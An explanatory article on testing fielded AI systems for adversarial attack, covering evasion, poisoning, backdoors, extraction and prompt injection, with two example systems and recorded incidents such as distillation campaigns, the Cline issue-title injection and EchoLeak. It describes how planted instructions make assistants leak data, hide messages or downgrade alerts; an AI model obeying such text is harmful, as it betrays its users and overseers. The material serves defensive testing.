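# Testing AI Systems for Adversarial Attack After Fielding, and Planning for It

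## What is an adversarial attack on an AI system in service?

An adversarial attack on an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a deliberate attempt to make it fail, misbehave or reveal confidential information. The attacker may paint a pattern on a truck so that a camera system misidentifies it, slip corrupted examples into a system's training data, or hide instructions in an e-mail that an AI assistant will read. A system is in service once an organisation has put it into real use, a step that military testers call fielding. Anyone who can reach the system can then try to attack it until it is taken out of service.

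AI systems are vulnerable to ordinary computer intrusions, like any software. Adversarial attacks in the narrower sense exploit the way these systems learn from statistical patterns in data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists early examples including researchers' fooling of spam filters in 2004 and corruption of a program for recognising computer worms in 2006. The field grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found an efficient way to compute deceptive inputs for neural networks. Researchers published more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024.

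### The model and the system around it

A model is the part of an AI system that makes predictions or writes text. It might take an image and return the label "truck", or take a question and return a paragraph. The rest of the system includes the camera or mailbox that supplies the input, the software that prepares it, the network, the stored training data, the screen that shows the result and the person who acts on it. The glossary of the US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of military AI, defines a model as a component that produces outputs from a given set of inputs. It defines an AI-enabled system as any software, hardware or tool that runs wholly or partly on AI.

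*Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) bases its three stages of testing on this division. Testers first examine the model alone, then the whole system, and then the system in use, to check that it still performs as intended. The survey found plenty of research on the first stage but little on the other two.

An attack can deceive the model without causing harm if an analyst checks the image and corrects the label. The surrounding system can also make a fault in the model much worse. A language model with no tools that follows a planted instruction may only write a bad summary, but the same model with permission to send email can send files out of the company.

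### From developmental testing to sustainment

Testing gathers data on how a system behaves under stated conditions, and evaluation judges the data against stated criteria. Practitioners treat the two as one activity, called test and evaluation. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (National Academies, 2023) describes the path that the US Department of the Air Force (DAF) has traditionally followed. In developmental testing, engineers look for faults while the system is being designed and built, and check it against its technical specification and contract. In operational testing, which comes next, representative users operate the system against a realistic opponent, under conditions as close as possible to combat. A system that fails goes back to developmental testing.

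A system that passes its tests goes into the field. The service declares initial operating capability when an ordinary unit can use the system effectively. Full operational capability may follow several years later, and traditionally marks the end of testing and development. Sustainment, which includes repair, supply and upgrades, then continues for as long as the system is in use.

This sequence suits AI poorly because a fielded model seldom stays the same. The National Academies committee was certain that deployed models would meet conditions absent from their training data and expected developers to monitor, retrain and redeploy them regularly. Each retraining produces a new model that must be evaluated under both the old and the new conditions. The Department of Defense now requires operational testing of AI-enabled systems to extend into operations and sustainment.

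The test plan is the set of documents that specifies what testers will examine, when, with what resources and against what criteria. Part of the testing is done by a red team, the people or programs that have permission to attack the system to find its weaknesses. A red team usually reports an attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of the attacker's goals that at least one attempt achieves. The two rates can differ widely because an attacker who makes a hundred attempts at a goal needs only one to succeed. Between tests, a monitor (any automatic check on the running system) raises an alarm when something looks wrong.

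### Kinds of attack and the access each one needs

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks partly by what the attacker can access. An attacker may control some of the training data, the inputs, the model's internal parameters or its source code. Some attackers can only send queries and read the answers, and some control a document or web page that the system will read later. Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's design and training in full, while in a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing about them.

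Evasion means altering an input, or the physical scene behind it, so that the model gets it wrong. In a well-known demonstration, researchers put black and white stickers on road signs and a classifier misread them. Evasion works on a finished model, so it can happen from the first day in service onward. The attacker needs influence over the input, and if the input is a photograph, access to the scene is enough. The attacker can design the alteration without knowing the model's internals. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues, and an attacker who cannot query the target can train a substitute model, develop the attack on it, and then use that attack on the target.

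Poisoning corrupts the data from which a model learns, or the documents that it later retrieves. An attacker can poison training data after fielding only if the developer retrains the model. Some industrial plants, for example, use a model to detect cyberattacks on their equipment. Normal readings shift as a plant ages, so operators often retrain the detector on data from the running plant. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during that period can teach the detector to overlook the real attack later. The attacker needs a way to get examples into the training data, but does not need to control their labels, which are the correct answers that accompany them. Researchers call poisoning with correct labels "clean-label" poisoning.

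A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In the first backdoor attack on image classifiers, in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any image with the patch. Backdoors are the only type of attack in the literature that requires control of both training data, to plant the behaviour, and later inputs, to show the trigger. An attacker can plant a backdoor before fielding, through a public dataset or a ready-made model, or afterwards, at any retraining or update. Backdoors in ready-made models can survive the buyer's own further training.

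Extraction requires only the ability to query the model, so a system is open to it as soon as outsiders can use it. The attacker queries the model many times and uses the answers to build a working copy or to recover information about the training data, such as whether it included a particular patient's record. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that an exact copy is impossible, but an attacker can practice evasion on a substitute that performs about as well. Terminology varies between sources. The Department of Defense manual uses "extraction" to mean retrieving information or features from data by means of AI, and "interrogation" to mean querying a system to obtain information.

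Prompt injection affects only systems that run on language models. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on in one stream of text, so an attacker can place instructions in the material. The injection is direct when the user does this, and indirect when a third party writes the instructions into an e-mail, web page or document that the model will read. The victim of an indirect injection is often the user. Vassilev and colleagues describe a message that makes the assistant in a mail program forward certain e-mails to the attacker, or send similar malicious e-mails to every contact, so that the attack spreads like a worm. Both forms act on a running system. The indirect form requires no account or technical access, only a way to put text where the model will find it. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October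 that the security company Barracuda had found phishing messages designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as their human users.

How seriously a tester should take a published attack depends partly on the access it requires. The National Academies, in *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), found that existing research dealt with attacks that need unimpeded access to the model, and judged these unlikely to be practical against Air Force systems behind ordinary protections. The committee thought intrusion into the surrounding software and networks might be the larger risk. But it noted as exceptions that an opponent can alter the surroundings without touching the system, recover training data with limited access to the model, or develop an attack on an accessible model and transfer it to a protected one. The committee's judgment also assumes protections typical of a guarded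 military system. An assistant that opens mail from strangers gives them much of the access those protections are meant to deny.

### Attack or accident

The committee found no standard definition of "AI corruption" and wrote its own. It defines the term as "the deliberate or unintentional manipulation" of a system's data, hardware or software that makes the output missing, inaccurate or misleading, denies people some or all use of the system, or exposes hidden information used to train or configure its AI component. The cause may be an attacker who destroys a sensor or breaks into a server, or it may be heavy rain, fog or a hardware fault.

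This definition is based on the effect, which suits anyone who has to keep a system working. Fog and deceptive paint both make a recogniser miss trucks, and the commander lacks the same information either way. The Department of Defense likewise requires test plans to account for "inadvertent or malicious data poisoning". Vassilev and colleagues, however, exclude accidental flaws from their taxonomy.

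A tester needs the broad definition to notice trouble, and then has to find out whether it comes from an attack or from a natural cause such as fog. An adaptive attacker studies the recogniser and changes method when the defence changes, so last month's failure rate is a poor guide to next month's. The remedies can also conflict. The usual remedy for drift, a change in inputs or behaviour over time that nobody intended as an attack, is to retrain on fresh data from the field. If an opponent has been choosing what those data contain, retraining completes the attack. The National Academies committee called this an inherent trade-off of learning from operational data.

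Average performance often won't show whether a system is under attack or declining for ordinary reasons. Suppose a recogniser finds 95% of the vehicles in view, and an opponent treats one vehicle in a hundred with a pattern that cuts the detection rate for those vehicles to 5%. The overall rate falls only to 94.1%, a drop that a week of bad weather could also cause, yet the recogniser now misses almost all the vehicles the opponent wanted to hide.

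### Two example systems and their attack surfaces

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can try to get in, affect the system or take data out. For AI, the National Academies committee added data in the operating environment, the model's supply chain, and retraining to the usual list. Two invented systems show how much the attack surface depends on the design.

System A is a vehicle recogniser on a drone. The drone photographs the ground, a model marks and names the vehicles, and analysts check the results. Every month the developers retrain the model on images from the field, using labels the analysts have confirmed or corrected.

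| Point of attack on System A | What the attacker needs | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| The scene below the drone | Paint, netting, decoys or a choice of where to park | Evasion; showing a trigger |
| The camera and the data link | Equipment within range, or an intrusion into the link | Blocking or altering images |
| Field images for retraining | Some idea of where the drone flies | Clean-label poisoning; planting a backdoor |
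| The analysts' labels | An insider, or mistakes that pass the check | Poisoning with false labels |
| Public datasets, ready-made models, open-source code | A place in the supply chain | Poisoning; planting a backdoor |
| Training computers and the monthly update | A conventional intrusion | Theft or replacement of the model |
| The drone itself | A crashed or captured aircraft | A copy of the model for white-box study |

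The scene is the easiest of these for an attacker to reach, and tampering with it can help the attacker twice, since a vehicle that deceives the camera today may be in the training data next month. Extraction by query is difficult because outsiders cannot query the recogniser. The analysts are a real protection against false labels but a weaker one against omissions. If they see only the images in which the model has marked something, a successful evasion leaves them nothing to check. The committee found in 2023 that the effects of attacks on people and AI working together were not well understood.

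System B is a language-model assistant for office staff. It reads e-mail from outside the organisation and can use office tools to search files, change calendars and send messages. It handles 50,000 requests a day.

| Point of attack on System B | What the attacker needs | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming e-mail and attachments | An address to write to | Indirect prompt injection |
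| Shared files and other documents it retrieves | Permission to add or edit one | Indirect prompt injection; poisoning of the document store |
| The user's own request | An employee's account, honestly held or stolen | Direct prompt injection; extraction |
| Results that the tools return | Control of some of the content, such as a calendar invitation | Steering the assistant's next step |
| The underlying model and its updates | Access to the supplier or to its training data | Poisoning; planting a backdoor |
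| Servers, accounts and stored instructions | A conventional intrusion | Theft of data; changes to the assistant's behaviour |

Anyone with an e-mail account can reach System B's most exposed point. The assistant works in steps, and the result of each step becomes input to the next, so an instruction in one message can lead it to use its tools to search the files and send a reply. Vassilev and colleagues describe research in which a single poisoned document was enough to serve several of an attacker's aims, so an attacker needs to tamper with little of the document store. Analysts check System A's results, but System B receives about 35 requests a minute, day and night, so people can review only a sample and automatic monitors have to watch the rest.

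## Why does passing a test before fielding not settle the matter?

A test before fielding covers one version of a system, a limited set of inputs and the attacks its testers know about. A pass is limited evidence of how the system will perform in later years, for four reasons. Testers cannot try every possible backdoor trigger. Developers tune their defences to known attacks and familiar data. The system changes after the test, sometimes without a new version number. The results also become less useful with age, even if nobody changes the system. These problems vary in seriousness from system to system, and there is a respectable argument that ordinary computer security makes some of them matter less than the research literature suggests.

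### Searching for a hidden trigger

An ordinary test will miss a backdoor unless the test inputs happen to contain its trigger. The National Academies committee called testing against all possible triggers "intractable". If a language model works with 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the trigger is a sequence of five, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible sequences. A laboratory that tried a million a second would need about ten billion years to test them all. A trigger can also be a writing style, or a colour filter over a whole image.

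Testers have cleverer ways to search for backdoors. TrojAI, a research programme that the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity announced in 2019, had teams compete to find backdoors in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods. In weight analysis, a program checks the model's parameters for statistical anomalies. In trigger inversion, it works backwards from the model's behaviour to an input that would set off a backdoor. Trigger inversion was arguably more successful, especially on larger models.

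In a 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams had a perfect area under the curve (AUC) of 1. AUC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. But every backdoor in the official test worked on more than 95% of the inputs that contained its trigger. When evaluators tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely and in the worst case fell close to guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question-answering models the detectors typically lost less than 0.05. Still, an unreliable backdoor is enough for an attacker who can show the trigger many times.

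Testing also has theoretical limits. To certify that a model is robust, a verifier has to establish that no small change to an input alters the answer. To find a backdoor, it has to look for a trigger that works across a whole set of inputs, checking each candidate against all of them. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proved that for a common type of network, finding a trigger belongs to a harder class of problem than certifying robustness. No manageable number of robustness checks can replace the search, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. This result concerns the worst case, and many real models may be easy to check. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can build a backdoored model that no efficient test can tell from a clean one. *Undetectable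 Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) gives a newer construction. Existing detectors look for structural traces of an attack, and under a similar assumption no efficient program can find the traces of this one.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) showed that an attacker who can only poison labelled examples is less able to hide a backdoor. Whatever training procedure taught the model to recognise its trigger can teach a second model to recognise it too. A defender with full access to the model, and as many labelled examples as the attacker used, can therefore reconstruct the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. But some of those examples must set off the backdoor, and these are hard to get. In practice they come from red teaming or the analysis of an incident, so testers may have none before fielding. Even an incident may not reveal enough, since *Removing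 the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports that other patterns can still activate a backdoor after defenders have neutralised the known trigger.

A backdoor scan before fielding is worth the effort, but a clean result only makes a backdoor less likely. A trigger can exist even without a malicious supplier. Reese and colleagues found that honestly trained models learn exploitable shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass.

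### Defences tuned to known attacks

In Finding 5-2, on defences, the National Academies committee said that research relied on benchmark datasets, which do not adequately simulate attacks in operation. It observed that ordinary performance often falls as robustness improves, and that nobody understood this trade-off well, even on benchmarks. It also concluded that developers design defences against known attacks, and that these defences "are not effective for novel attacks".

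Later work on language models supports much of this and measures the problem. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained detectors to recognise malicious prompts from a language model's internal activity, using 18 datasets with 105,000 examples. In the usual test, where a detector trains on part of each dataset and is tested on the rest, the AUC was 0.996. When Fomin instead withheld one whole dataset at a time for testing and trained on the others, the AUC fell to 0.912. Given one malicious and one harmless prompt, the detector would rate the harmless one as more likely to be malicious in about 1 of 11 pairs, up from 1 of 250. Across four models, the gap between the two tests ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

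The likely reason is that the datasets have recognisable formats, and many of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless examples. A separate classifier correctly identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. A detector can therefore score well by learning to treat anything formatted like office e-mail as harmless. That shortcut would be dangerous in System B, the office assistant, where attacks arrive as office e-mail.

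Some public test collections are also old. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) criticises several popular ones for repeating dated templates that many filters have already learned to catch, such as a command to ignore previous instructions. Their harmless examples are often short greetings or factual questions that no filter should confuse with an attack.

A detector with an AUC of 0.912 is still far better than guessing, so "not effective" is too strong. Broader training also helps. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026), researchers added attack examples to the training data of programs that spot faked media. This protected best against attacks similar to those in training, but training on a wider range of attacks improved results on unfamiliar ones. Some TrojAI teams likewise built detectors that generalised better as they met more kinds of model.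 A tester can measure how much performance still drops on unfamiliar attacks by withholding whole families of attack from training, as Fomin withheld whole datasets. That test still uses a fixed collection of attacks, and an attacker who adapts is harder to defend against.

### Changes after the test

Most AI models do not learn by themselves in the field, according to the National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023), but their performance can change significantly whenever developers update them. Each retraining therefore calls for regression testing, which repeats earlier tests to check that nothing has got worse. After a year of monthly retraining, the model that passed System A's original test is a dozen versions old. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) notes that armed forces buy hardware over decades, while the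 AI models inside it may need updating within hours.

System A's updates have version numbers, but System B's behaviour can change without any update to its model, because it also depends heavily on the system's standing instructions, tools, permissions and the documents it can retrieve. If an administrator connects the assistant to a payment system six months after the test, a planted instruction that the testers had accepted as a minor risk can now make the assistant send money, even though the model has not changed.

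The model may also change after the test if an outside supplier runs it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers sent hourly queries to 189 commercial endpoints, the addresses where suppliers' models answer requests. In just over four months, shifts in the models' output led them to suspect 37 changes, at 29 endpoints belonging to seven suppliers, though they could not confirm them all. Two suppliers declined to give details, but one of them said it makes changes regularly. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists safety updates, cost savings and infrastructure changes among the usual reasons, and says customers have no guarantee that the model behind an endpoint stays the same. Such changes can affect security. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the safety behaviour and accuracy of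 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had shifted measurably within months.

The most systematic account of how such changes undermine testing comes from Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They studied AI agents, systems that use tools and take a series of steps to pursue a goal. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and counted a practice only if the source made clear what it examines, at which stage and against what criterion. They found that the methods rely on eight assumptions about the system under test, all of which agents weaken.

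| Assumption | What testers take for granted | What weakens it in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | They can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | The agent combines actions in ways nobody listed |
| Specifiable inputs | They know at the design stage what the system will receive | The agent selects sources while it runs |
| Fixed connections | The set of tools and linked systems stays as tested | Tools and further agents join later |
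| Repeatability | Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Small differences build up from step to step |
| Current evidence | A result holds until someone declares a change | Memory and new connections alter behaviour without a declaration |
| Stable objective | The goal stays fixed from test design to execution | The agent reorders priorities as circumstances change |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents pass one another free text that no specification covers |
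| Supervision | An operator understands the system and has time to intervene | Speed, opacity and delegation reduce both |

In their review, Richard and colleagues inferred most of the weaknesses in these assumptions from the properties of agents and did no experiments to confirm them. They also relied on public documents, so they may have missed solutions that classified programmes already have. Several of the assumptions remain reasonable for System A, which has no memory or tools and pursues no goal of its own, but System B weakens most of them.

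### Evidence that goes out of date

The assumption about current evidence matters most for a system in service, because the paperwork does not change when the assumption fails. Richard and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical naval system that maintains a picture of the ships and aircraft around a task group. The system keeps this picture from one watch to the next. It stores its own inferences alongside the sensor reports and presents both in the same way. After some weeks, its behavior depends partly on memory that did not exist when it was tested. But the software version is the same, and normal procedure requires a new test only after a declared change, so nobody orders one. The configuration records still list the system as tested and unmodified.

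Freezing the memory would fix this, but it would remove the feature the navy wanted. An attacker who gets a false report into the memory can also change the system's later behaviour without altering any file under version control.

Test results become less reliable over time, even for a model that has no memory and that nobody updates. The landscape below a drone changes with the seasons, dirt collects on the lens, and an update to the camera's software can alter the images slightly. The National Academies committee warned that such shifts often degrade performance slowly and are hard to detect. Attackers also find new methods. The committee expected attacks on AI to develop as quickly as attacks on networks had in the early 2000s, so a test against every method known in one year may omit the most common method of the next.

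Test results lose their value at different rates for different systems, and nobody has published a general rate. Richard and colleagues propose that programmes attach expiry conditions to their evidence and name someone responsible for what remains uncertain. In practice, this requires retest triggers, which are events written down in advance after which the programme must test again.

### How much ordinary security can prevent

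The National Academies committee gave a serious reason to worry less in its Finding 5-1, where it judged that attacks needing unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against protected Air Force systems. An organisation can keep training data on a separate network, limit the rate of queries and require every user and program to prove its identity at each step. The Department of Defense calls this approach zero trust, because being inside the network is not enough to get access. The committee believed that zero trust, applied over the whole life of a system, would cover much and perhaps all of the AI attack surface. If so, a model that passes its tests and stays behind these protections is reasonably safe, and a programme with a limited budget might do better to spend it on network security than on defending against exotic attacks. When the committee reported, though, the department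 was applying zero trust only to its enterprise systems.

The committee accepted that some attacks need no access to the protected model. An attacker who wants to deceive System A could practise on a public vehicle detector. The deception may not work on System A, but the attacker loses little from failed attempts at home and alerts nobody.

An attacker can also avoid the protections by changing the physical scene. Authentication can prove that an image came from the drone's camera and that nobody altered it on the way, but it cannot rule out that the truck in the image is draped in netting designed to fool the recogniser.

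Text that the system reads is an attacker's most accessible route. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) describes an AI assistant that sorts alerts for a company's security team. An attacker plants instructions in material that the assistant later retrieves, and the assistant downgrades a serious incident so that no analyst sees it. The attacker doesn't steal a password or break into a server, so a conventional penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) would find nothing. The case is an illustration, without a measured success rate. Zero trust offers limited help here because the assistant is authorised to read the material. Checking the format of incoming data doesn't help much either because, as Richard and colleagues point out, a correctly formatted document can still contain a malicious instruction.

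Finding 5-1 still holds for attacks that need access. For example, an intruder who cannot reach System A's training computers cannot replace its model. Planting one of Goldwasser's undetectable backdoors also requires control of the training process or the parameters. Access controls deny outsiders that control, but not a dishonest supplier. Allahbakhsh and colleagues regard conventional penetration testing as the right tool for exposed interfaces, excessive permissions and vulnerable plug-ins. The finding is therefore a better guide to a closed system built in-house than to System B.

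### What a test before fielding does establish

A test before fielding can show that a system meets its requirements under the tested conditions and can also expose some attacks. Poisoning that lowers general performance should show up when testers use data the developers never had, unless the attacker has corrupted those data too. Operational tests can reveal the effects of weather, noise and worn sensors. A red team can establish whether particular attacks succeed with a stated level of access and number of attempts.

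Suppose testers draw 3,000 requests at random from System B's normal traffic and none causes a failure. They can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on such requests is below about 0.1%. That is useful to know, but at 50,000 requests a day it still allows up to about 50 failures daily. The result also provides no upper bound on the failure rate for messages that an attacker writes to cause a failure.

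Testing also provides a baseline for later monitoring. An agent can behave differently on two runs of the same task, so operators need to know how much variation is normal before they can interpret a difference observed in service. Richard and colleagues recommend running the agent many times on the same task while keeping the model version, settings, tools and starting memory fixed, and recording each sequence of steps and tool calls. If System B searches the file store in 10% to 14% of requests during these runs, a rise to 20% in service gives its operators a reason to investigate. Richard and colleagues also warn that a good average can hide severe instability on particular tasks, so a single overall success rate is not an adequate baseline.

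A baseline includes any fault already in the system. If poisoned data caused System A to overlook one type of truck before anyone tested it, a monitor that compares this month's detections with the baseline will show nothing unusual. To discover the fault, someone has to compare the detections with what was on the ground.

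## Which attacks on fielded AI systems have been recorded?

Attackers have used fraudulent accounts to copy commercial language models on a large scale. In early 2026, someone used a credential exposed by a prompt-injection flaw to publish an unauthorised software release. There is less evidence for other kinds of attack. Researchers have found serious flaws in widely used office assistants and have deceived a vehicle's cameras with projected patterns, but there are no known victims of either kind of attack. Most of the recent poisoning cases are demonstrations.

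### Extraction through fraudulent accounts

Distillation is training one model on another's output. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but a competitor can also do it without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model, Claude. The paper attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

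A single request from such a campaign can look harmless, but across accounts Anthropic noticed near-identical prompts arriving tens of thousands of times, synchronised timing and shared payment methods. It traced the accounts to the companies through network addresses and request metadata, in some cases with help from other firms that had seen the same activity. To hide the activity, one proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the extraction requests with those of unrelated customers.

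Anthropic gave no start dates, so outsiders cannot tell how long detection took, but it caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic responded by adding new detectors, tightening checks on the account types that the operators had abused most, and sharing technical indicators with other companies.

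*數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from 台灣產經新聞網, describes a June letter in which Anthropic told two US senators about a further, larger extraction campaign. People linked to Alibaba had allegedly used about 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a heavy legitimate user could easily match.

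By October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) had reported early evidence that new defensive methods cut the amount of data harvested by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) adds that the safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning. But a developer can count only the extraction it recognises, so the measured amount would also fall if some operators had become better at hiding.

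OpenAI's case has the clearest timeline. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) describes a campaign to extract the model's protected reasoning, the internal working that users don't normally see. The attackers had found a way to make the model reproduce encrypted reasoning from another conversation. OpenAI saw low-level activity on 1 July 2026, and on 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. By 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign, there were 15,000 suspicious users. The company fixed the bug, banned the accounts, tightened sign-up and expanded its network monitoring.

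The campaign therefore ran for about four weeks, but OpenAI may have noticed it sooner. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* refers to the "earliest observed activity", which its staff could have found in old logs after they noticed the campaign. Outside researchers reported a similar vulnerability in August, by which time the attackers had already used theirs. OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the activity to people working for Moonshot AI, but Johnson notes that it published no technical evidence.

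The official account came later still, in September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory that named six firms and dated the activity to at least late 2024. The agencies found that the firms spread their requests over several providers so that no single provider would see the whole campaign. Some of the advisory's details need care, because it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025.

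### Prompt injection against working agents

In December 2025 Cline, which makes a programming assistant, set up an AI agent to sort the problem reports, called issues, that anyone could post on its public code repository. The agent could run commands on its computer, so a stranger could plant instructions in an issue's title and have the agent carry them out. That computer shared temporary storage with Cline's nightly release process, which held the credentials for publishing software under Cline's name.

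The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw within two weeks. The dates below come from Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) and from *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an independent reconstruction.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline puts the agent into service |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately and Cline does not act |
| 31 January | An account that the reconstruction attributes to the attacker opens and closes test issues |
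| 7 February | Khan sends a last e-mail, which Cline ignores |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw; Cline removes the agent within about 30 minutes, but deletes the wrong credential |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | An intruder uses the surviving credential to publish a release |
| 17 February, 11:23 a.m. | By this time Cline has published a clean version and revoked the credential |

Cline left a reported flaw unfixed for 39 days. The test issues suggest that an attacker knew about the flaw before Khan disclosed it publicly, and so that keeping it secret did not protect anyone. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, links to a statement by Khan that he had tested only on a copy of the repository.

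The unauthorised release installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users had not asked for. About 4,000 people downloaded the release, according to the account quoted in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). Cline found no malicious code or theft of user data, but did not explain how it learned of the release. According to the blog hackernoobtips, the security company StepSecurity spotted it in 14 minutes. If so, most of the eight-hour exposure came after the release had been detected.

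Cline then compared all releases from the period with its source code and found no other unauthorised ones. It removed the AI sorting agent and replaced its long-lived npm publishing credentials with a method that ties each release to a particular build. When the earlier attempt to replace the credential failed, staff had checked it on a management page, which showed no active credentials. Cline now requires staff to test the old credential itself.

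A December 2026 case involved a supplier instead of a criminal. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a developer whose agent was making ordinary queries through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool. After about an hour, some of the replies contained instructions for the agent to provide the user's login name, the computer's network address, the agent's task and its operating instructions. The queries needed none of this information.

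The developer repeated the requests with a separate program and confirmed that the replies came from Alibaba's own servers. Another forum user could not reproduce the replies. Within days the company said the text was a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, and promised to stop sending such countermeasures in the form of prompts. There is no sign that any agent handed over the data. Whatever the motive, a trusted supplier had put instructions in a tool's output, and tool output is one of the points where System B, the office assistant, can be attacked.

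### Flaws that researchers found first

The best-documented flaw in an assistant like System B is EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how a single e-mail from outside could make Copilot send confidential information to an attacker's server. The user only had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the e-mail, without clicking on anything. The attack got past a filter for injected prompts, a filter for links and a restriction on outside web addresses.

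The security company Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft finished fixing it on its servers in May, and both companies published details in June. Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10 and said it knew of no attacks on customers that used the flaw. The demonstration e-mail included an instruction to Copilot not to mention the message, so a victim would probably have noticed at most a broken image.

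*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares EchoLeak with ShadowLeak, a flaw that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Researchers reported ShadowLeak in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. As with EchoLeak, there is no known campaign against users. The stolen data would have left from the service's own computers, so a customer could have searched the records of every office browser and laptop without finding a trace of the theft.

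Researchers still find such flaws often. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) counted four teams that broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026, one of them by poisoning an agent's memory. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection. The phishing messages that Barracuda found in October were apparently an attempt to use the technique, but they don't show that any theft succeeded.

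### Poisoning and the supply chain

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, run by the US non-profit MITRE. One of its case studies, submitted by the security company Trend Micro, traces how an intruder could go through a software supplier to poison the process that builds a model. Trend Micro based it on a "real-world scenario" but did not name a victim or give a date. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS data, lists a poisoned add-on for the ClawdBot assistant from January 2026. The entry is labelled an "exercise" because a researcher made the add-on as a proof of concept.

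*Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a more concrete supply-chain case. In 2025, researchers reported a malicious update to a tool server, a program through which AI agents use outside services. The update secretly sent an attacker a copy of every e-mail the server processed. The survey does not record how long this went on or how the researchers noticed. The attacker didn't have to deceive a model, because the agents were already passing their e-mail through the server.

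None of these cases involves a real adversary corrupting a fielded model's training data. An attacker could poison System A, the drone's vehicle recogniser, through its monthly retraining, but the evidence for this threat still comes from experiments.

### Physical attacks

The most striking recent physical experiments concern stereo cameras, which many vehicles and robots use to judge distance. Software finds the same point in the left and right images and measures its shift between them. The distance Z equals fB/d, where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the lenses and d is the shift in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and lenses 0.3 metres apart, a car 10 metres away produces a shift of 30 pixels.

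Stripes disrupt the matching because they look alike. If the stripes repeat every 10 pixels and the software matches a stripe with the one next to it, it may measure 40 pixels instead of 30 and place the car at 7.5 metres. If it picks the stripe on the other side, it may measure 20 pixels and place the car at 15 metres.

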